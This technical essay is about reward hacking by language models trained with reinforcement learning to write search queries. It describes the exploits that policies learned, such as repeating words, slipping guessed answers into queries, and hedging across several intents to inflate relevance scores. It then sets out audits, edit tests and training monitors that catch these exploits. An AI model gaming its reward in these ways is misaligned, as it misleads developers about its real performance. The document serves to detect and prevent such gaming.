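Question-answering datasets often include answers but don't list the relevant documents. A developer can then reward any query that retrieves a passage containing the answer. DeepRetrieval's version gives 5 points if the first such passage is among the top five results, 4 if it is among the top 20, and so on down to 0.1 for the top 3,000. If no passage in that range contains the answer, the policy loses 3.5 points.

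A passage can contain the answer string without answering the question. For a TriviaQA question about the number of the Star Trek film called *The Wrath of Khan*, the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two". Almost any query about films should retrieve a passage containing "two". For a SQuAD question about the American football player Demaryius Thomas, the surname alone counts as correct. On questions like these, good and bad queries would often get the same reward, so the reward would not push the policy away from the bad ones.

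*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for an agent that answers questions in a conversation. For short answers, each query is scored on whether the answer appears anywhere in the passages it retrieves. The reward is the best score among all the agent's queries, so one good query earns the full search reward however many poor ones the agent also issues. Mo and colleagues add this reward, at half weight, to a reward for the final answer. Neither reward directly penalizes extra queries.

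The most reliable way to find a passage containing the answer is to put the answer in the query. Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection and measured how often it happened. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for words in each query that matched an accepted answer and couldn't have come from the question. Claude then removed those words, and the researchers compared the results of the original and cleaned queries.

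| Dataset | Queries with a guessed answer | Answer in first result: plain question | Answer in first result: DeepRetrieval | After removing the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 22.1% | 21.9% | 35.5% | still strong |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | 48.2% | 58.4% | large drop |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | little change |

These rates come from the paper's main text. Its appendix gives higher rates (33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%) without explaining the difference, but the order of the datasets is the same. Both sets probably understate how often the model guessed, because the method counts only guesses that match an accepted answer and misses queries that contain a wrong name.

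Jiang and colleagues think the differences between datasets show that the model adapts to each one, which seems right as a description of the training. TriviaQA asks about widely known facts, which a language model can often recall. Guessing is harder on SQuAD because many of its questions, such as "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", make sense only beside the passage they came from. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still guessed fairly often on SQuAD, and their queries did worse than the plain questions.

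It is less clear whether searching with a guessed answer counts as exploitation. People who suspect that the answer is Toni Morrison will also type her name to check, and a page confirming her Nobel Prize is what they need. Some search systems have a language model invent a passage that might answer the question, called a pseudo-document, and search with it. If the model's knowledge helps find evidence, there is no obvious reason to forbid using it.

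Guessing helps most on facts the model already knows, where search is least necessary. A policy that learned to guess on TriviaQA may do much worse on recent events or a company's private documents, and its TriviaQA score would not reflect this. A wrong guess may retrieve pages about the wrong person, which could make the error look well supported.

Unlike the name alone, the query "Howard University graduate Nobel literature 1993 Toni Morrison" would still have a fair chance of finding the right page if the guessed name were wrong, because its other words describe the question. It is therefore best to treat a guess as useful knowledge when it is added to a complete query and as exploitation when it replaces the question. A developer can measure the difference by swapping each guess for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another novelist, and checking how much worse the results get.

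### Correctness of the final answer

Search agents usually run several searches before they answer, and many developers reward only the final answer. With GRPO, every query in a run then gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. An agent might search for the monarch and find Naratheinkha, search for "burma burma king king" and find nothing useful, then look up the father, Narathu, and correctly answer "Pagan". If two of five runs on this question are correct, each correct run has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one has −0.82. The update raises the probability of "burma burma king king" as much as that of the two useful queries.

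Senseless queries don't necessarily spread. If they occur equally often in correct and wrong runs, the credit and blame cancel out on average, so training leaves them roughly as common as before. They spread if they tend to accompany success, for example because runs with more searches succeed more often. They can also survive when the model can answer correctly without searching, since the queries then don't affect whether it is right. Both risks are inferred.

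Poor queries are common in successful runs, though most are only vague or redundant. *QREF* examined 300 runs by WebSailor-32B, an existing search agent that can send a batch of queries at each step. GPT-4.1 judged whether each batch left out known constraints, was too unspecific, or searched for the same thing repeatedly. Of the 27 runs with a correct answer, 16 contained at least one batch with one of these faults. A reward for the final answer would have reinforced those batches along with the good ones. *PiCA* (2026) also lists redundant queries among the steps that receive undeserved credit.

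Training also often penalises good search steps. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 43.97% of the search steps that GRPO penalised in a 7-billion-parameter model were probably good. It counts a step as good if all the documents it found also appeared in successful runs on the same question. Human judges checked 100 such steps and found 89% helpful.

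Wu and colleagues also saw training collapse. The model began to produce garbled text and then repeated single words, in one case after 58 of 205 training steps. The reward fell as the text broke down, so the model wasn't exploiting it, though the output may resemble query degeneration. They link the collapse to penalties outweighing rewards for most of the training. It did not occur after they reduced the penalties for probably good steps and balanced the rest.

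Giving each search its own credit improves results. Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions with labelled supporting passages and used them to train the same 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. They scored each version by its average F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, across seven datasets.

| Training signal | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
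| Plus a bonus for evidence found, shared by the whole run | 52.64 |
| Plus credit for evidence, given to the query that found it | 54.34 |
| The same credit, shuffled among queries from different runs | 52.22 |

It matters which query gets the credit. With a simpler signal, which checks only whether the retrieved text contains the answer string, the score was 53.51 when credit went to the right queries and 50.39 when it was shuffled. The shuffled score was lower than the score from training on the final answer alone.

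The model with correctly placed evidence credit also found more of the labelled evidence, 32.0% on average instead of 27.5%. However, this credit does not depend on the query's wording. It can prevent a useless query from being rewarded for another query's success, but the policy can still exploit the retriever.

Rewarding individual searches can also create loopholes. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) warns that dividing the evidence found by the number of searches would reward an agent for stopping after one lucky result. Wu and colleagues feared that their model would repeat good searches to avoid penalties, so they gave no relief from penalties to a step whose reasoning or documents largely matched an earlier one. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) penalises repeated searches directly. It also gives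 no reward for a correct answer if the agent has recorded no facts from its searches, which removes most of the benefit of answering from memory.

### Hits on expected entities

*QREF* trains a separate model to rewrite an agent's queries and rewards it for finding the people, places or things that the agent needs at each step. A query hits an entity if at least three of the top ten result snippets mention it, and a batch of queries hits it if any one query does. The reward compares the rewritten batch with the agent's original one:

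- +1.0 for an entity that only the rewritten queries hit
- +0.1 for an entity that both hit
- −0.8 for an entity that only the original queries hit
- −0.2 for an entity that neither hits

The reward is the average score over all expected entities. If there are three, and the rewrite keeps one, gains one and misses one, it earns (0.1 + 1.0 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.3.

The easiest way to hit an entity is to search for its name. That is fine if the agent already knows the name, but often the name is what it is trying to find. A rewriter could guess several candidates and send one query for each, since a single hit counts for the whole batch and wrong guesses don't lower the reward. The prompt instructs the model not to leak possible answers into its queries, but the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

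The penalty for empty results wouldn't stop such guessing either. It sets a batch's reward to −1 only when the reward is already negative and at least half of the queries return nothing. If one guess succeeds, the batch can keep its reward however many of the other queries return nothing.

*QREF*'s results don't suggest that the rewriter made many bad guesses. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 39% of the trained rewriter's queries for WebSailor produced no useful evidence, compared with 71% before reinforcement learning. The queries within a batch also overlapped less than the agent's own. But a leaked answer that happens to be right retrieves useful evidence, so neither measure would reveal it. A developer could check for leaked answers by comparing the names in each rewritten query with those in the question and the agent's reasoning so far.

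### Auditing a reward before training

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends auditing for reward hacking whenever models train against an imperfect reward. For search queries, much of this is possible before training, because a developer can write degenerate queries by hand and see what they score. A small audit might go as follows:

1. Choose about 100 training questions, including some that the retriever already handles well and some on which it fails.
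2. Write two sound queries for each, one fluent and one made of keywords.
3. Add degenerate ones: the main name five times, a long list of loosely related terms, the correct answer alone, a wrong answer of the same type, a very common word, and a list of several possible meanings, which fooled the relevance model in *CoRe*.
4. Score them all with the exact code that will run in training, including the query parser, the length limit and the number of results.
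5. For each question, count how often each degenerate query beats or ties with the better of the two sound ones.
6. Read the documents behind the wins, change the reward or the labels, and score everything again.

Query scores have to be compared within each question, because GRPO compares them that way. A string with a poor average score may still score best on a large group of similar questions, such as those about people. If a name repeated five times scores the same as a good query, training will neither favour nor discourage the repetition.

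Reading the retrieved documents helps show what needs fixing. If "howard howard howard" wins because the labels count every page about Howard University as relevant, better labels will help more than penalizing repetition. If a keyword query wins only because the parser mishandles question marks, the parser needs fixing. After any change, the sound queries should keep most of their score.

A reward for the final answer needs a different test because it doesn't score each query separately. The developer can take successful runs, replace one query in each with a senseless one, and let the agent continue from there. The share of runs that still end with the correct answer shows how often a senseless query would receive the full reward.

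An audit covers only the strings someone thought of, and a policy will produce many more. *QREF*'s training alone used about 100,000 queries. A short trial run can reveal some of the strings the audit missed. The developer reads the run's highest-scoring queries, adds any odd ones to the test set, and repeats the audit before starting the full run.

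## Measuring how far the queries have moved from the questions

Once a policy has trained for a while, a developer can compare its queries with the original questions. The first close study of this kind, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), examines the question rewriter ActiveQA. Two of ActiveQA's developers, Bulian and Ciaramita, also worked on the system that wrote "What name howard howard university?".

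### ActiveQA before and after reinforcement learning

ActiveQA puts the rewriter between the user and a question-answering system. The questions are clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The SearchQA dataset supplies them in lower case and without common words, along with snippets from a Google search.

*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) describes the training. The rewriter started as a translation model trained on United Nations documents in six languages and then on pairs of English questions with similar meanings, so it could paraphrase questions before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, BiDAF, a neural reading model, used each rewrite to pick an answer from the clue's first ten snippets. The reward was F1, the word overlap between BiDAF's answer and the correct one.

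Buck and colleagues think BiDAF behaved much like a ranker, even though it is a reader. They suspect that reading tests of the time required little more than matching patterns and finding the most relevant snippet. That would explain why the rewriter learned old search techniques, such as giving rare words more weight and reducing words to their stems. They did not test this explanation.

One clue reads 'Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote "War and Peace"' (Leo Tolstoy). It went through these versions:

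- the clue as the rewriter received it: "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace"
- the rewrite before reinforcement learning: "Who influenced count wrote war?"
- the rewrite after reinforcement learning: "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

The wording figures below come from about 12,000 development questions, and the answer scores come from a separate test set. Mean term frequency is the average number of times each distinct word occurs in a query, so a value of 1 means no word is repeated.

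| | Original clues | Rewriter before reinforcement learning | Rewriter after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per query | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Mean term frequency | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Fluency under a language model | middle | highest | lowest |
| F1 of the answers | 34.6 | 31.0 | 36.8 |

Buck and colleagues report that after training, 99.8% of the rewrites began "What is name", but they also count 165 rewrites with other openings, which would make the share 98.6% at most. They call this pattern puzzling and guess that it happened because almost every answer is a name of some kind. In 12.5% of the rewrites, the model changed the form of a word, as with "influence" for "influenced". Sometimes it invented a word, such as "densey" for "dense". BiDAF could still use such words because it also processes text character by character.

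Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter turned the same keyword-like clues into mostly well-formed questions, so the odd style must have come from the reward rather than the clues.

The stock opening may inflate some of the averages, though. If the word count includes it, the trained rewrites have only about nine other words, slightly fewer than the clues. The opening also adds to the repetition. In "What is name is name humorous poem poem bear city city?", a rewrite of a clue about the limerick, half of the repeated words belong to the opening.

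BiDAF had been trained on the keyword-like clues, so full questions differed from its training data. The low score of the fluent rewrites therefore doesn't show that fluency itself is harmful.

Buck and colleagues also tested how well the rewriter paraphrased image captions. Reinforcement learning lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human paraphrases, from 11.4 to 8.6, but improved its answers.

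### What to compare the queries with

To tell what reinforcement learning changed, a developer needs queries from the same model before that training, as in the middle column of ActiveQA's comparison. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) logged the queries of two search agents trained by reinforcement learning, Search-R1 and AutoRefine. Question words such as "who" and "which" were 25–50% less frequent in the agents' queries than in the original questions. But the models might have preferred keywords even before reinforcement learning, and the comparison includes no queries from that stage.

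Agents add a further difficulty because each query depends on what earlier ones found. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore held the search history fixed. They ran trained agents on 2,000 questions and, at every step, also gave the history so far to the untrained model and asked it for the next query.

Under three of the four training methods, the trained model's queries found fewer supporting documents than the untrained model's. When only the final answer was rewarded, training lowered recall from 41.7% to 37.2%. The fourth method, GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps, raised recall from 40.0% to 49.6%. A developer could run text measurements on the same pairs of queries.

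Published analyses of trained agents seldom examine the wording of queries closely. *KARL* (2026), for example, focuses on search length, query diversity and recall.

### Seven measurements and their blind spots

Query length is the easiest thing to measure. Tracking it would have exposed the problem in the PubMed model whose queries kept growing, but it can't detect a policy that replaces good words with the same number of bad ones.

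The normal length also depends on the question. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 million logged requests to a research search service and found that searches for facts averaged 7.6 words, while searches that needed reasoning averaged 12.7. A shorter query may cover only one part of a question. In Pezzuti and colleagues' experiments, the HotpotQA questions averaged 15.7 words and needed several documents to answer, while the larger Search-R1 model's queries for them averaged 8.3 words with BM25. Commercial chatbots also shorten what people type. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15.

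A developer can measure repetition by stemming the queries and then computing either the mean term frequency or the share of queries that repeat a content word. Both measures catch "howard howard university" but miss a string of synonyms.

Other repetition scores measure something different:

- Repeated phrases: *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) treats these as a sign of reward hacking in story writing, where one reward raised the score from 11.5 to 13.6. A score that counts only phrases of two or more words would give the Gandhi rewrite zero, because no pair of neighbouring words occurs twice.
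- Words that occur only once: Pezzuti and colleagues report a share of 21–43% for agents' queries and 62–78% for the original questions. They seem to have counted across all the queries together. Several queries about one question naturally share words, so this says little about repetition within a query.
- Near-identical queries in a row: in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), agents that repeated themselves more were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83. There were only six agents, and five of them did so on at most 1.5% of moves.

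The median number of documents that contain each of a query's words is a measure of how rare those words are. It can show whether a policy is moving towards names and technical terms or towards words that occur everywhere, but not whether the words belong to the question. ActiveQA's rewriter chose rarer words than the clues both before reinforcement learning, when its answers were worse, and after it, when they were better. Rarity can also rise in a normal search. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots add dates, places and names as a search goes on, so comparisons should use queries from the same step.

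It helps to trace where a query's new words come from. Ning and colleagues found that 54% of the new words in later queries already appeared in documents the agent had retrieved. Words found in neither the question nor those documents are worth reading first, since they may be guesses at the answer.

The share of queries with the same first three words would have revealed "What is name" immediately. It also catches a policy whose queries no longer depend on the question. Buck and colleagues warn that their rewriter could settle on one meaningless rewrite for every clue and still earn some reward, because BiDAF could often guess what a likely answer looked like. This check would miss a stock phrase at the end of a query, so it is safer to count the most common three-word sequences anywhere in the queries.

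Fluency is usually measured as the average log-probability per token under a frozen language model. Garbled text scores low, but so do keyword queries that work well with BM25, and a fluent question about the wrong thing can still score high.

Stock phrases also distort a query's average log-probability. Suppose nine words of a query have log-probabilities of −8 each and the three words of a familiar opening have −2 each. The opening raises the average from −8 to −6.5 without making the rest any clearer. Buck and colleagues therefore removed "What is name" before scoring fluency. Long repetition causes a similar problem, since a language model tends to assign a word a higher probability after it has appeared several times in a row.

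The usual way to measure similarity of meaning is to embed the question and the query and compute their cosine similarity. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) reports that more than 95% of a trained rewriter's 2,750 rewrites scored above 0.9. The same rewriter corrected 402 wrong answers but made 110 right answers wrong, so high average similarity does not make every rewrite safe.

Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and the query detects a change of topic but can miss a small change that matters, such as a different year. The embedding model should be different from the retriever used in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit that retriever's quirks.

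Another simple measure is the share of the question's important words that remain in the query. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a language model rewrote financial questions without reinforcement learning. Rewriting harmed 23.6% of the queries when the model was told to keep all technical terms, and 42.4% when it was told to expand freely.

Reconstruction is the same reader test, with a person or a model as the reader. The result is hard to judge. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that a judge who compares two texts for similar meaning tends to reward repeated wording. From the Gandhi rewrite, a reader might produce "Who influenced Gandhi and wrote about peace?", which sounds close to the clue but has several possible answers. It is better to check whether the reconstructed question has the same answer as the original.

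Model readers can also be too good at interpreting queries, since a model might make sense of a scrambled query that a person could not follow. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), language models were given reasoning about competition mathematics problems with the words in random order and still answered correctly 62–90% of the time.

Models can also be too poor at interpreting queries. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a model turned an agent's keyword queries into questions. The agent had searched for "61,880" with the words "football attendance" to find out which match had drawn that crowd. From the query alone, the model wrote a question about what the number was. It got the meaning right only when it could also see the agent's reasoning. Many people would probably have guessed correctly, so a developer should have people read a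 sample of perhaps 100 queries before trusting a model's verdict.

### Edit tests

An edit test can show which feature of a query earns the reward, which none of these measurements does. The developer changes one feature of the learned queries, retrieves again and compares the scores. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they removed guessed answers. ActiveQA's rewrites became more repetitive as the answers improved, but Buck and colleagues did not remove the repeated words and run BiDAF again.

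Three edits cover most of the features discussed so far:

- Delete duplicates, keeping the first occurrence of each word.
- Shuffle the words, several times with different random orders.
- Restore the grammar by having a language model turn the query into a proper question, without adding any content words.

The last edit is the hardest to do cleanly, as Meng and colleagues' experiment shows. They tested the questions with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight search agent, on a fixed collection of web documents. The table gives the share of the relevant documents the agent found. SPLADE-v3 is a retriever that matches words using learned weights, and Qwen3-Embed-8B is a dense retriever.

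| Retriever | Agent's own queries | Questions written from the query alone | Questions written from the query and the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.6% | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 47.0% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that neural retrievers do worse on keyword queries because they were trained on natural questions. That may be true, but the middle column suggests that making the queries grammatical did little by itself. The clear gains came when the model could also read the agent's reasoning, which contained information missing from the query. The agent also reran its whole search each time, so its later queries could differ too. To test the effect of edits, it is cleaner to save the queries first and edit only those.

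An edit can also lower the score of a good query, so every edit needs to be tested on the original questions as a control. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping two random words in Natural Questions queries lowered Contriever's nDCG@10 by about 3%, and lowered the scores of several newer retrievers by more. Removing common words from the same questions lowered BGE-M3's score by about 20.5%. On MS MARCO, whose queries are shorter, removing common words lowered every retriever's score by between 3% and 10%.

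### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains one policy against BM25 and another against a dense retriever, then tests both on the same 200 questions. The scores below are invented nDCG@10 averages.

| Version of the query | BM25 policy, on BM25 | Dense policy, on the dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Learned query | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Learned query, duplicates deleted | 0.43 | 0.57 |
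| Learned query, words shuffled | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Learned query, grammar restored | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Original question, words shuffled | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Original question, with the learned query's repetitions added | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Most of the BM25 policy's gain comes from repetition. Deleting duplicates removes 0.09 of the 0.12 points, and adding only the same repetitions to the original question produces 0.10 points. Restoring the grammar gives the same score as deleting duplicates, presumably because a normal question contains each name only once. Shuffling the words doesn't change the score, as expected, because BM25 ignores word order. If shuffling had changed the score, the developer would need to check whether the engine was executing operators or quoted phrases.

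Repetition contributes little to the dense policy's gain. Shuffling the words lowers its score by 0.09 points, but the original questions also lose 0.04 when shuffled, so only about 0.05 points of the loss are specific to the learned queries. Word order evidently affects retrieval more for these queries than for ordinary questions, perhaps because the policy has learned to write statements that resemble the documents. Restoring the grammar does not reduce the gain, so the developer could show users readable questions.

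Averages can hide opposite effects, so the developer should also count how many questions each edit helps and harms.

Repetition can earn the reward whether the BM25 policy has adapted or found an exploit. A further test is to repeat a randomly chosen content word instead of the one the policy chose. If the gain disappears, the policy has learned which words should get more weight. A search engine that accepts explicit weights could then apply them without repeating words in the query.

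The other check is to remove a query's duplicates and give it to a reader. Without its duplicates and stock opening, the Gandhi rewrite becomes "gandhi influence wrote peace". It is still hard to understand because the rewriter also dropped "count" and "war". Restoring those two words and running BiDAF again would show whether dropping them had helped.

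## Monitoring training while the reward is still rising

A rising reward can hide exploitation during training. TikTok faced this problem with a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites video searches, and *CoRe* explains how the developers noticed it. When someone searches right after watching a video in their feed, the model reads the query and information about that video, then writes a longer query meant to capture what the user wants. The developers retrain the model every week on new search logs.

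### How the reward works

No one can label the "correct" rewrite of a search, so the developers base the reward on which videos people clicked. They use the relevance model that already helps rank videos in the live search engine. Given a query and a video, it returns a score from 0 to 1. For each rewrite, the training code averages these scores over three groups of videos:

- S_pos covers videos that users often clicked, weighted by click rate.
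- S_neg covers videos that users usually ignored, weighted by how often they did so.
- S_rand covers five videos picked at random from the whole collection.

The basic reward is:

reward = (S_pos^1.1 / S_neg) × (S_pos / S_rand)^0.05

A rewrite earns a high reward if the relevance model scores the clicked videos well above the ignored ones. The second factor adds a little if the clicked videos score above random ones, which is easy to achieve.

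The policy generates 30 rewrites for each search. The training code pairs the two best with the two worst, and the policy learns to prefer the better one in each pair. As in GRPO, though the method is different, each rewrite is compared only with others for the same search. If the user's own query clearly outperforms all 30 rewrites, the policy learns to prefer that query, so copying the user's query is sometimes the intended behaviour.

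### How the pilot policy gamed the reward

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week and more of them hit the 30-token limit, even as the reward kept improving. The developers read the rewrites and found two causes.

The policy had learned to hedge by adding clauses that named several possible intents. If the user in the earlier "crepe cake" search had just watched someone eat one, a hedged rewrite might be "crepe cake eating videos, easy recipe, how to make, best shops". The relevance model gives slightly higher scores when a query shares words with a video, so the extra clauses also raise the scores of videos about recipes and shops. The clicked videos typically covered more intents than the ignored ones, so hedging raised S_pos and hardly changed S_neg. If S_pos rose from 0.36 to 0.40 and the other two averages stayed the same, the reward would rise by 13%.

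The policy receives the last video so that it can infer which intent this user has. Hedging defeats that purpose, even if it is arguably reasonable when clicked videos cover several intents. Someone reading the hedged query couldn't tell whether the user wanted to watch, bake or buy a cake.

The other cause was the length limit. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, because the live ranker would also receive only those. This made the score realistic, but there was no penalty for hitting the limit, so training did not teach the policy to finish before it.

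The developers then multiplied the reward by a length-and-stop penalty:

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98 if the rewrite hits the limit

Here L is the rewrite's length in tokens. A rewrite that hits the limit keeps 97.1% of its reward. A 2.6% increase in S_pos cancels this very mild penalty, and the hedge in the example would still win easily. The penalty mostly matters when rewrites score about the same.

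*CoRe* argues that such small penalties add up when a policy's whole output drifts towards long text. That seems doubtful when rewrites compete only within the same search. If all 30 rewrites hit the limit, they all lose 2.9%, and their order doesn't change. With GRPO, a factor shared by the whole group would cancel out. A penalty like this is therefore safer to add early, while many outputs still end on their own.

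### The promotion gate

Each week's training starts from the deployed model and produces a candidate to replace it. The developers test both models on the following week's logs and promote the candidate only if it passes all seven checks.

| Metric | What it measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | the reward, including the penalty | higher than the deployed model's |
| S_pos | relevance to clicked videos | higher than the deployed model's |
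| S_pos / S_rand | relevance to clicked videos compared with random ones | higher than the deployed model's |
| Entropy | how evenly the model spreads probability over its ten likeliest next tokens | within a set range |
| Surprisal | how improbable the candidate itself finds its own rewrites | within a set range |
| Mean length | tokens per rewrite | within a set range |
| Cut-off share | share of rewrites that hit the length limit | within a set range |

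The first three metrics are reward-like, and the other four measure stability. *CoRe* doesn't publish the ranges, but it gives a doubled cut-off share as an example of a change that should block promotion.

Over five months, the gate promoted 16 of 20 candidates. It rejected one because the main reward fell and three because of the stability metrics alone. In those three cases, the reward stayed almost flat while at least one stability metric moved, and the next week's candidate didn't show the same change. The developers interpreted these changes as drift that the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged. The rejected models never went live, so it's unknown whether they would have harmed search. The evidence that stability metrics can expose gaming comes from the earlier pilot, in which the reward rose as the policy gamed it.

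After a rejection, the next candidate starts from the deployed model, so it doesn't inherit the rejected candidate's drift. Slow drift could still build up across promotions. If rewrites grew by half a token with each promotion, they would be eight tokens longer after 16 promotions. Comparing every candidate with a fixed early model, as well as with the deployed one, would reveal this.

The reward-like metrics come from the same relevance model as the training reward, so testing on new logs can reveal overfitting to one week's searches but not a bias in that model. In online experiments, users changed their queries significantly less often with the deployed rewriter, which is more independent evidence that it helped.

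The developers also limit the damage from a bad rewrite by using its scores alongside those for the user's original query. When they tried replacing the original query's scores with the rewrite's in the final ranking stage, some engagement measures improved, but they saw more unsafe content and more irrelevant results on searches where the model had misread the user's intent.

### What the penalty changed

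To test the penalty, the developers trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with it and one without, and evaluated both on data from the following week.

| Metric | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| S_pos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| S_pos / S_rand | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Mean length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Cut-off share | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Surprisal | 0.218 | 0.254 |
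| Entropy | 0.441 | 0.508 |

The penalty cut the share of rewrites that hit the limit by more than half, and all three reward-like metrics improved slightly. But the rise in the full reward means little because the full reward includes the penalty. Each rewrite that hits the limit loses 2.9%, so lowering the share of these rewrites by 44 percentage points would by itself raise the average full reward by about 1.3%, which is the whole gain.

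The other two metrics, S_pos and the basic reward, don't include the penalty, so they are better evidence. S_pos rose by 5%, which should have raised the basic reward by about 6% if S_neg had stayed the same. The basic reward hardly changed, so S_neg probably rose too. The shorter rewrites seem to have matched both clicked and ignored videos better without separating them any better. The rise in S_pos is also surprising, since hedging was supposed to inflate it. With only one run of each kind, some of these differences could be chance.

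The fall in mean length came from fewer rewrites hitting the limit. If the rewrites that hit it count as 30 tokens each, those that ended on their own averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 19 with it. A developer who tracked only the finished rewrites would have thought that the penalty made rewrites longer.

Surprisal and entropy were both lower without the penalty. The model without the penalty had a surprisal of 0.218, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.80 per token, compared with 0.78 for the model with it. An alarm set only for improbable text would therefore not have flagged the wordier policy.

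This is partly because the candidate measures its own surprisal, and a policy that has learned to write "howard howard howard" every time will assign that string a high probability. Measuring surprisal under a frozen model, as in the fluency measurements described earlier, avoids this problem. It might miss hedging, though, since a list of intents can be ordinary language.

### What to log

Standard training software already records much of what a developer needs. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists the mean length of all outputs, the mean length of those that ended on their own, the share that hit the length limit, entropy and the spread of rewards. The share that hit the limit is called "completions/clipped_ratio" and is separate from the "clip_ratio" metrics, which measure how often the algorithm restricted an update. The software records KL divergence, a measure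 of how far the trained model is from the reference model, only when the KL penalty is on, and the penalty is off by default.

If the policy reasons before it writes a query, these figures cover both the reasoning and the query. The developer then has to log the query's length separately, along with measurements of its text such as repetition and similarity to the question.

It also helps to log how many outputs contain no usable query, because the query usually comes last and is lost first when an output runs too long. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, saw this happen to a model that answers yes-or-no legal questions when they deliberately rewarded surface features (citations, legal jargon and length). As the reward climbed, mean length rose from 136 tokens to about 250, against a limit of 256, and the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.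 Retrieval rewards seldom favor length directly, and a format term should discourage missing queries, but the count takes almost no effort to keep.

The developer should set alarm limits before the run starts, because warnings are easier to dismiss once the reward is rising. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book based on small training runs, suggests two starting points: stepping in when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, or when KL divergence passes about 0.5. CoRe's wordy candidate had an entropy of 0.441, so a floor of 0.10 would probably have missed it, although the two entropy figures may not be directly comparable. It is better to measure how much each metric normally varies for the starting model and to set both an upper and a lower limit.

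### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop training is that an independent measure of quality keeps falling while the training reward rises. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with a cheap language model as the judge that set the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded the answers. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

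Yang and colleagues check whether the two curves move apart and ignore the size of the gap. A judge that is always too generous raises its whole curve, but that can't make the other curve fall. A gap can also exist while the policy is improving. At LinkedIn, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* that the training judge overstated a real gain by a factor of 2.4.

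For a query policy, the independent measure could be nDCG@10 with human relevance labels, or the score from a relevance model not used in training. One bad result may be noise, so *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after several declines in a row and keeping the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model). In its simulations, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Real runs may behave differently, but a rule that needs three declines can't help much if there are only three evaluations.

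A text alarm alone is a reason to pause and read the queries. If they have become shorter or more repetitive while the independent measure is still rising, the policy may just be adapting to the retriever. If the independent measure is flat, the cautious choice is to keep the old model and train again, as in CoRe.

### Which queries to read

Like the audit before training, automatic alarms cover only expected faults. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it unsustainable to chase such faults one at a time, and warns that a policy can exploit a cheap feature with little effect on KL divergence. At each evaluation, a developer could read about 50 queries drawn from four groups:

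- queries that beat the others for the same question by the widest margin
- queries that hit the length limit
- queries whose reward rose since the last checkpoint while the independent measure fell
- queries for randomly chosen questions, each beside the starting model's query for the same question

Only the random group shows what is normal. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used a similar comparison for a coding agent. A language model read 30 pairs of runs on the same tasks, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and preferred the later run in 25 pairs. With queries, the reader test should be done before looking at the question.

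If a query seems to hedge by combining several intents, the developer can delete all but one and score it again. If the reward drops but the independent measure doesn't, the policy was probably using the extra intents to exploit the relevance model.

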